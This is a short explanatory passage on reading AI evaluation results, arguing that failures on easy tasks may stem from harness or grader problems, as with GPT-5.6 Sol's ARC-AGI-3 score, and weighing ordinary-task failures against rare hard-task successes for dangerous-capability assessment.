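A failure on an easy task refutes the claim that the system can reliably do whatever a person can. It is weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability the task requires, because the cause may be an ambiguous instruction, a bad grader or the harness. For example, changing two harness settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A failure that persists across harnesses and rewordings is much stronger evidence of a missing ability.

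An employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should therefore give most weight to its failures on ordinary tasks, such as when Astra misread its own broken experiment. Rare successes on hard tasks matter most to an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to misuse the model can keep trying until it succeeds once.
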